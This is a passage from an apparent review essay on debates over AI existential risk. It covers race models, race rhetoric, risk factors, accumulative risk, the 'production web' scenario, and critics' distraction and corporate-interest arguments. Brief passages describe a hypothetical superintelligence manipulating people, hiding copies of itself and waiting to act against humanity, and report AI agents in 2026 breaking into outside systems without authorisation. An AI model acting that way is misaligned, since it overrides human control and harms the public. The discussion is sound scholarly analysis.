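| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and extra competitors usually do too. The risk falls when μ is higher, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead.

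The zeros in the table depend on the generous assumption that any team willing to accept a lower score can have perfect safety. If nobody has solved alignment, a team could take every known precaution and still cause a disaster. The race in the model also ends when one team wins, whereas real companies have released one system after another without any of them winning outright. The percentages are therefore no guide to the actual risk, but the model does establish that a race can be very dangerous even if every team chooses sensibly from its own point of view. In that case, replacing one reckless manager would not help much.

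Bostrom later gave two more practical reasons why a close race discourages safety work, which Vold and Harris summarise. Developers may be able to design or install some controls only when a system is nearly finished, so the leading team would have to pause while its rivals caught up. A safe system may also run more slowly, or do less, than an unsafe one. A team two years ahead could perhaps accept both the pause and the weaker system without losing its lead, but accepting either might be enough to lose a two-month lead.

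### Talk of a race

Belief in an AI race can cause harm even if it is false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, therefore considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. Developers who think a rival is close behind have a reason to skimp on safety. Military language also encourages competitors to see each other as enemies. A government that expects a rival to dominate the world through AI has a motive to attack before that happens, which could start a war that involves no AI.

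Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh linked this danger to a responsibility by discussing what researchers could do about it and looking for descriptions of AI development that would encourage collaboration. In their view, even people who only write or speak about AI have some influence over the risk.

Talk of an AI race has since increased. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that a US government commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they judge that China does not so far appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials who say they must win the race could help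 to start it.

The rhetoric is also useful to people who oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the largest technology companies promote the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. They have a commercial interest in it, though that doesn't make it false.

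A defender of racing can reply that changing the vocabulary won't slow down a determined rival, and that the side that holds back may lose everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. They argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely and safety research less effective, so it is in nobody's self-interest. They think *e* in the model above should be lower than many governments assume. A state's ability to act on this safely depends partly on the ways out of a race, such as agreements that each side can verify.

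The competitors' interests may also differ from the public's. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, wrote in Time that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might. They could then accept a risk that would make no sense for the public.

### Nuclear weapons and malicious use

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by making nuclear war more likely. Vold and Harris argue that a mistaken belief that a rival has a system able to find missile submarines could be enough to destabilise deterrence, even if nobody has built one. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. But they think an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

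A race could add to this danger by speeding up military decisions. States that are falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments might both go to war expecting to win.

Someone might use AI maliciously, for example to design a deadly airborne virus or to break into the systems that run critical infrastructure. Vold and Harris point out that the damage would have to go well beyond an ordinary catastrophe to count as existential, and that AI would probably be only one of the causes. A person with a design for a virus would still have to make it and release it, so people outside the AI industry could also stop the attack, though some of them have very little money to do so. Ord noted in 2020 that the United Nations' Biological Weapons Convention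 had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

### Present AI as a risk factor

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) extends this reasoning to AI that already exists or is under active development. The term "risk factor" comes from Ord and means a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it is not an existential catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the fighting, but the war could push states to develop or use much worse weapons.

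One of their causal paths runs from social media to a pandemic:

1. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they use AI to select posts that will keep people on their sites.
2. Angry and alarming posts hold people's attention, so the AI recommends more of them, along with posts that fit what each user already believes.
3. Users become more polarised and false claims spread more easily. Organised disinformation campaigns take advantage of this.
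4. When a pandemic comes, fewer people trust the authorities enough to wear masks, stay in quarantine or accept a vaccine.
5. A disease that a better-informed public might have contained spreads much further and, in the worst case, threatens humanity's survival.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite COVID-19 misinformation and research on social media as evidence for the early steps, but they say only that AI has "arguably" driven the loss of shared understanding in countries such as the United States. The last step is the largest, since COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening human survival.

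Some invented numbers show how a risk factor works. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance this century of a disease that would end humanity if people responded badly, and a 10 per cent chance that they would. The risk of extinction is then 0.1 per cent. If AI-generated misinformation raises the chance of a bad response to 15 per cent, the risk rises by half, to 0.15 per cent, even though nobody used AI to design the disease. The same misinformation might also weaken the response to climate change or a nuclear crisis, so its total effect could be larger than its effect on any one of these risks.

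Other paths to existential catastrophe have fewer steps. An AI arms race could divert money and attention from other dangers, or lead developers of AGI to neglect safety. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these paths as arrows on a diagram and find that tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They suggest that this tension deserves particular attention, but call such conclusions highly uncertain because they have no estimates of how strong each effect is. One arrow runs from AI to climate change, and they support it partly with a 2019 estimate that training a single language model could release about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits well over a hundred million times that amount every year. Training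 is now done on a far larger scale, but the diagram does not distinguish very small effects from large ones. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, such as help in detecting a new disease, so they show that present AI could raise existential risk, but not that it does so on balance.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the pandemic example, AI makes another danger worse. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI's own harms could combine into an existential catastrophe. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, on which the risk comes from a superintelligent AI that abruptly causes extinction or permanent decline. Ord had written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

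Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative existential risk, which builds up from many smaller AI-related harms instead of coming from one decisive event. The harms gradually make societies less resilient, until something sets off a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. She compares this with climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total may do irreversible damage. The harms can also worsen one another. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then uses to justify more surveillance.

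She illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

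In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

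The cyberattack is as sudden as anything in the decisive scenarios, but it is so destructive only because the world is already fragile. A country with trusted officials, spare generators and sound banks might get through the same blackout with a few bad weeks. Governments could therefore reduce this kind of risk without knowing what the trigger will be, by repairing the weaknesses that would let one failure lead to the next.

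### Grave, but perhaps not existential

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the collapse she describes would be terrible but not existential, since humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

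This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The world's economies did recover from COVID-19. To show that a collapse would be existential, a defender of the accumulative hypothesis needs to identify something that would prevent recovery, such as a tyranny that nobody could overthrow or a war that ruined most farmland. If recovery were possible but very unlikely, whether the collapse counted as existential would depend on whether existential catastrophe means lost potential or lost expected value.

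Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms pose a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. Most of her practical proposals would still apply, because a government doesn't need to prove that a collapse would be permanent before protecting the power grid. But anyone who prioritizes existential risks because they threaten all future generations would no longer have that reason to prioritize accumulated harms.

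A further objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the real world is complicated and that monitoring and computer simulations could help. That is reasonable, but complexity doesn't make a story more probable. If a collapse required six independent failures, each with a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be less than 2 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because failures can make one another more likely and other combinations might also cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and it is hard to say more than that until someone has done the simulations.

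### When no single institution is mainly responsible

Kasirzadeh recommends combining two approaches to governance, one for each hypothesis. For decisive risk, she proposes central control similar to that over nuclear weapons, with emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI. For accumulative risk, she proposes many oversight bodies, each watching one part of society and sharing what it finds, much as financial regulators look out for risks to the whole banking system.

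Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by responsibility. They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Five of their six classes involve identifiable creators, who may have underestimated how much effect their product would have, wrongly expected it to do good, ignored a harm they foresaw, or built it as a weapon for criminals or for a state. In the remaining class, "diffusion of responsibility", no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the technology that does the harm.

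"TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but the paper also describes a fictional case, the "production web", in which they might not be.

The story begins with software that helps managers make decisions and works so well that it replaces them. Companies that automate completely can sell more cheaply, so the others copy them or fail. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. For years, most people are better off. By the time people agree that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on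 the companies too much to shut them down easily. At best, people face decades of hardship after a shutdown, and at worst humanity dies out.

In this story, nobody sets out to build the production web, and each company automates because its competitors do. The damage might be permanent because people cannot live without the system that is harming them, whereas Kasirzadeh's reply does not explain why the damage might last. But the story assumes that AI can do almost every job and that governments fail for years to control companies on their own territory. It therefore requires AI much more capable than present systems, though not one system that outwits everybody.

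The difficulty of blaming any one contributor, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, does not remove the responsibility to prevent such harm. Critch and Russell's class concerns who created the technology, and an agent can have a forward-looking responsibility for a danger it did not create. They compare the problem to lead in food. A diner can't notice the tiny amount in one meal, and no single meal does much damage, but a regulator can test food and set a limit. They want regulators to examine algorithms in a similar way, and at least one institution to monitor algorithms worldwide and check that people can still shut them down.

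Companies that deploy AI also have duties that testing one copy of a system would not reveal. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One copy gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies acting at once would produce a dangerous crowd. Somebody therefore has to track how many copies are running and what they do together. States are in a more awkward position, because the government that should regulate a race may also be competing in it.

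On this view, ordinary AI ethics is part of preventing catastrophe. Critch and Russell count racism, misinformation and election interference among the things that can weaken humanity's ability to survive as a healthy civilisation. Kasirzadeh rejects a sharp division between social and existential risks, and wants safety researchers to study the compounding of social harms as seriously as they study superintelligence. Engineers who stop a social media site from recommending false medical advice would then be working on both AI ethics and the prevention of catastrophe.

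Kasirzadeh grants, however, that not every social harm has existential implications. If the aim is to prevent a collapse, the harms that matter most are probably those that make societies less able to cope with an emergency, such as insecure power grids and distrust of health authorities. A biased hiring program may hardly change the chance of a collapse, but its makers should still fix it because it may seriously wrong the people it rejects.

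## The view that talk of extinction misplaces responsibility

A third group of writers thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as those the biased hiring program rejects, and from the companies and officials who should answer for that harm. In June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price answered them in *Big bang, low bar*, with an argument that depends on how unlikely a catastrophe must be before anyone may ignore it.

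### The critics' case

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) begin *AI and the falling sky* with a Buddhist tale. A fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare concludes that the world is ending, and the stampede it starts nearly carries all the animals into the sea. Jecker and colleagues want people to take seriously the risk that AI could threaten humanity, but alongside other ethical concerns, which they worry will be neglected in the rush to address extinction.

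Some of the bioethicists' examples come from medicine. In one preliminary study, the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. Other people are missing from the data altogether. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, generated none. Developers who train systems on such data can easily overlook whole populations. None of this threatens the species, so anyone who ranks risks by Bostrom's scope and severity will rank it low.

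Jecker and colleagues also object to who is ranking the dangers. Many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders who profit from AI. This gives them a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias their judgement about the primary one and can do so even without their noticing. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found none from African or South American countries, where people might weigh the dangers differently. Some African philosophers, for example, treat past, present and future generations as one community but allow some partiality towards the living, so they can care about the future without adding up trillions of possible lives.

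Jecker and colleagues also think it inconsistent to halt AI development because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to become existential. That assumption is disputable, since Ord put the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war. A government that neglects nuclear weapons could also resolve the inconsistency by doing more about them while still halting AI development.

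AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, also criticizes optimists. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to destroy humanity both tend to treat superintelligence as inevitable. Citizens are then left to discuss how to align a machine that is coming anyway, instead of who should build which systems and under what limits. They say both extremes fail to address responsibility. Their reasoning seems to be that nobody has to justify a development that everyone considers inevitable.

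This is a fair criticism of some company leaders. It is much less fair to campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, or to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. People who call for a ban or a pause believe that AI development can be stopped.

Müller and Spielkamp also distrust the arithmetic behind longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion then saves a thousand lives in expectation, so it ranks above a hospital certain to save five hundred. The one in a billion is a guess, but the multiplication makes it look like a measurement. The calculation also leaves out rights that no sum of benefits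 may override. This objection is strongest when the probability is tiny and the imagined population enormous, and weaker if the risk is anywhere near Ord's one in ten, because then the people already alive are reason enough to worry.

Critics often combine the claims that the risk is tiny, that discussing it takes attention from other harms, and that the discussion serves AI companies. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, AI companies could benefit from discussion of the risk even if the risk is substantial.

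### Chances to intervene

Four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argued in detail in 2023 that the risk is remote. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species can drive another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its climate or habitat, and that AI cannot yet do any of these on its own. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep them alive, much as people have a reason to keep the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them. Every major step towards such an economy would give people a chance to halt it.

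Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this and two other arguments into explicit premises and conclusions. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the critics' arguments are partly in the hands of an opponent here, but the reconstructions are useful. In slightly shortened form, the checkpoints argument runs:

- **P1.** Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
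- **P2.** These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
- **P3.** At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
- **C.** So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions at these points.

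Swoboda and colleagues doubt P3 for every checkpoint after the first. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they had finished building it, and then agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause the Future of Life Institute requested.

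This reply assumes that the superintelligence has nearly every ability it would need. An AI that broke into a mining company's computers would still need a way to dig up the copper, and one that killed its suppliers too soon would lose its electricity. Dependence on people therefore offers some protection, but only for a time, because a hostile system would have a reason to wait until the factories can run themselves. Companies may also automate those factories one by one for ordinary commercial reasons, as in Critch and Russell's production web, so that no single step seems like the time to stop. And people can miss a checkpoint, as when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 without anyone having decided that they should have access.

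The conclusion that people could stop a rogue AI is also weaker than the critics need. Richards and colleagues call extinction by such an AI "extremely unlikely", which assumes that people would act in time. They describe the checkpoints as red flags that would show when the risk was becoming more pressing, so somebody has to watch for them. Governments are the obvious candidates to monitor weapons, and the owners of data centres could monitor chips and electricity, though Richards and colleagues do not divide up the work in this way.

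They also infer that most AI researchers don't really find extinction plausible, because researchers who did would want to stop all AI research, and most don't. But people can carry on with work they think is dangerous if they expect a rival to do it anyway, as happens in the model of a race.

A related argument appeals to human frailty, meaning ordinary limitations such as carelessness, ignorance, greed and excessive trust in machines. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

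- **P1.** AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
- **P2.** If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
- **C1.** So people can reduce the risk in that way.
- **P3.** There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
- **P4.** If C1 and P3 are true, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.
- **C2.** So there is little need to spend much on it.

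This argument's view of responsibility is attractive because it holds developers, vendors, regulators and users responsible for the danger, and all of them can do better. It also gives a reason to improve regulation whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. The problem is mostly with P4. People may have to study the extreme scenarios to know which frailties matter, just as a bank has to know how robbers get in to know where its staff should be careful.

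P1 also has problems. Several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can answer that failing to notice the combination is itself a frailty, but then every technological accident counts as frailty and the premise doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough. They still accept that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, which is a large part of what the critics want.

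### Competition for attention

The distraction argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Swoboda and colleagues give it two premises:

- **P1.** Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
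- **P2.** If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
- **C.** So it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues find little support for its premises. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that the amount of attention is fixed. They point out that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that funders had kept supporting organisations working on it.

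This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction has made people ignore present harms. It is weaker evidence that there has been no distraction at all, because that depends on what would have happened without such talk. If funding for research on biased algorithms rose by 10 per cent in a year when it would otherwise have risen by 30 per cent, the talk of extinction slowed its growth, but nobody could tell this from the budget. A couple of decisions by one governor can't settle the question either.

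There are some trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues mention that a person worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which a person worried about AI takeover may consider useless. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting the open publication of AI models, which might help contain a dangerous system but could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies form a monopoly.

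Richards and colleagues go further. Governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems, so giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, while the converse, they say, is not true. But an official who spends Monday on facial recognition can't spend it on dangerous AI agents either. There would be an asymmetry only if work on present harms also did a good deal to prevent extinction and work on extinction did little for present harms. Richards and colleagues believe the first condition holds, but they weaken the case for the second by granting that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative AI, would bring immediate benefits.

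In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

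Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.

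| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
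| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause existential harm. In February they also seem to have increased concern about immediate harm. The only result suggesting that they distracted people from immediate harm was a 0.42-point fall in May, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

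The experiments therefore suggest that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation, contrary to the simplest version of the distraction argument. But the critics' more serious worry is about institutions, and these experiments cannot test it. A participant can rate every danger as serious, whereas a foundation that gives money to one research group can't give the same money to another. Nor can a survey show what a parliamentary committee would have discussed if its chair had read different newspapers. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction headlines before the first experiment began, so comparing it with people who read five more may miss the effect of the earlier ones. A better test would track research grants, regulators' staff time and the contents of bills over several years.

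### Who gains from the warnings

The corporate-interest argument starts from a reasonable suspicion that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. A writer in Undark asked why the people who build and sell AI are leading the call to focus on its existential risk, and suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat is far easier for them than dealing with present harms. Thorstad has also argued that companies use such talk to present themselves as careful about safety. Müller and Spielkamp explain that the subject might suit investors because their profits are safe as long as AI remains controllable, and nobody will be around to care about profits if it doesn't.

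That leaves out a third possibility, that the warnings persuade governments to restrict the product. A company that tells the public its technology could kill everyone takes a considerable commercial risk, and Swoboda and colleagues think this would make it a poor strategy for avoiding regulation. Industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of what they sold, and some AI companies have done the same. No leader from Meta signed the 2023 statement, and in 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, dismissed much of the speculation about future AI and said that current problems deserved full attention. If a commercial motive discredits warnings about extinction, it should equally discredit Clegg's reassurance.

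As with the talk of a race, a commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, and many who signed the statement, such as academics, had no AI company to protect. The corporate-interest argument is therefore of very little use in judging how large the risk is.

The point about conflicts of interest is more useful for deciding who should write the rules, which is mainly how Jecker and colleagues use it. A drug company may be right that its new pill is dangerous in large doses, but that is no reason to let it set the legal dose. Likewise, the point would stand even if AI executives were sincere and correct. The remedy is to give independent researchers, regulators and the people AI affects more say over policy, and this does not require anyone to stop talking about extinction.

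*Unmitigated?* (2026), which doesn't concern extinction specifically, compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with experts' judgements of which companies were most responsible for addressing each risk, and found no apparent relationship. If companies systematically hid the risks they were most responsible for, they would probably acknowledge those risks less than others, and the comparison doesn't show that. But companies also seem no more likely to mention a risk when they are responsible for it, which is hardly reassuring.

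### The loss of human judgement

Other critics use the word "existential" in a different sense. In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, published in Scientific American in 2023, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argued that AI threatens abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. People who let software decide whom to hire or who should get a loan lose practice at judging for themselves. Recommendation systems leave people fewer chances to discover a book or a place by luck. If chatbots end writing assignments, teachers will lose one of their main ways of teaching students to think critically. Eisikovits expects humanity to survive these losses but lead a diminished life, and he thinks fear of a cataclysm obscures these subtler harms.

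Part of the essay is out of date. Eisikovits called the paperclip scenario science fiction partly because AI carried out specific tasks and was far from being able to plan a series of steps towards a goal. Companies now sell agents that can plan this way. But this progress makes the worry about judgement more pressing, because people can hand over far more decisions than they could in 2023. The essay lacks evidence of how much ability people lose and whether they replace it with anything. Some losses may not matter much, since few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division.

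The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the harm begins with how people talk about AI. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) describes a conference at which she asked Yoshua Bengio why he called AI "superhuman" when it has no feelings, empathy or moral understanding. Bengio responded by asking whether she thought her brain was not a machine. Vallor concluded that they disagreed less about machines than about people. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Vallor thinks anyone who accepts this as a definition of intelligence has already reduced human beings to the work an employer would pay them to do.

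A defender of the control argument can grant nearly all of this. The argument requires a system that is better than people at planning, persuading or breaking into computers, and such a system could shut down a power grid without feeling anything. Vallor says she shares Bengio's concern about unreliable AI in defence and critical infrastructure and agrees that governments urgently need to control it better. She rejects the word "superhuman" and the picture of humanity that comes with it, but this objection to how people describe the risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

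Vallor told Nautilus that AI, together with the story people tell about it, "is undermining our sense of ourselves as responsible and free intelligences". In her book *The AI Mirror*, she calls one part of this "moral deskilling". *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review of the book in Comment, explains that people acquire virtues by practising them, so those who let machines do their moral and political reasoning may never learn to do it well. The duties that follow extend well beyond AI laboratories. Vallor imagines schools that teach children to love learning, lawmakers who tie tax relief for companies to human welfare, and voters who reward only politicians willing to be open about what they do.

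Whether this erosion could count as an existential risk depends on the definition. A permanent and drastic loss of humanity's moral potential would fit Bostrom's wording, even without extinction. The erosion could also make the control problem worse, although neither Eisikovits nor Vallor argues this. Someone has to decide whether an AI system's plan is acceptable, and a supervisor who has approved a machine's recommendations for ten years without thinking about them is unlikely to notice an unacceptable one.

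### Whom people hold responsible

If talk of extinction misplaces responsibility, as critics claim, people who hear a lot of it should assign responsibility differently from people who don't. No experiment appears to have tested this directly by presenting AI to some people as an extinction risk and to others as a source of present harms, then asking what companies, governments and users each ought to do.

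The closest test of this view is probably a small part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Before and after reading it, the participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for harm in short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.

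After reading the packet, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. But the results favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they gave to users and developers. The data were about five times more probable under no change than under a change for users, and about three times more probable for developers. The result for the AI itself was inconclusive. This is mild evidence against the critics, and it concerns only backward-looking responsibility for fairly ordinary harms. Hou and colleagues did not offer governments as an option. They also compared the packet's readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the study's other groups, who had read neutral articles about AI. This matters because the scenarios after the reading differed from those before it.

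The wording of extinction warnings may affect who is held responsible more than their subject does. Such warnings often describe AI as an agent with plans of its own, and Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this kind of language in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. Some students read that the chatbot "made an error", and others read a version that treated it as the company's tool. In the statistical model, students who read about an agent held the company less responsible. The effect is fragile, because that group's average responsibility score for the company was slightly higher, at 72 out of 100 against 69. Students with little experience of AI also held the chatbot itself more responsible when the story described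 it as an agent.

Hou and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that humanlike descriptions of AI made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured, including how much responsibility people assigned to developers. For now, the claim that talk of extinction makes the public hold companies less responsible is plausible but has very little evidence behind it.

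## How unlikely a catastrophe must be before scholars may dismiss it

Some critics not only say that present harms deserve more attention but also suggest that the existential risk is imaginary. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote of "long-term imagined risks" and urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". The editors of *Nature* contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks". Calling a risk imagined presumably means that its probability is zero, or so close to zero that nobody needs to think about it. Huw Price argues that hardly anyone is in a position to say this about a danger to the whole species.

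### Price's quarrel with *Nature*

Price calls his principle "big bang, low bar". The worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that critics could hold scientists and journalists to account for forgetting it.

Suppose a council can prevent a dam breach with a £10,000 inspection. If a breach would cost £10 million, the inspection is worth the money whenever the chance of a breach is above one in a thousand. If the dam stands above a city and a breach would cost £10 billion, the threshold falls to one in a million. But if inspectors catch only one dangerous fault in ten, both thresholds are ten times higher. The threshold for dismissing a risk therefore depends partly on how much paying attention to it would reduce it.

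Price first applied the principle to AI with the historian Matthew Connelly. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) called *Nature*'s dismissal of the risk "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged the journal to reconsider. Connelly was then director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director, so both were defending their own field. That October, *Nature* printed a letter from them, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price, writing alone, later called this kind of dismissal "little short of reckless".

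Price objects that the editors can't have had the expertise to rule out an AI catastrophe with the certainty that such a large danger requires. He doesn't claim that AI will cause one, or even that it probably will. He accepts that there are major figures on both sides, but he thinks people who want to drop the subject have to show that the risk is negligible, while people who want to keep discussing it only have to show that it isn't.

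Calling the danger speculative doesn't show that it is unlikely enough to dismiss. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, for example, describes AI superior to humans at every task as "an even more speculative concept than general AI". A claim is speculative when there is little evidence for it, which makes its probability uncertain but not necessarily low.

The editors contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", which implies that the existential ones aren't actual. Price thinks they were not entitled to make that judgement. If they had written only that present harms are more urgent, they would have had a good defence, that they were only setting priorities. A cancer charity may ignore heart disease without estimating how many people it kills.

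### *Challenger* and the airlines

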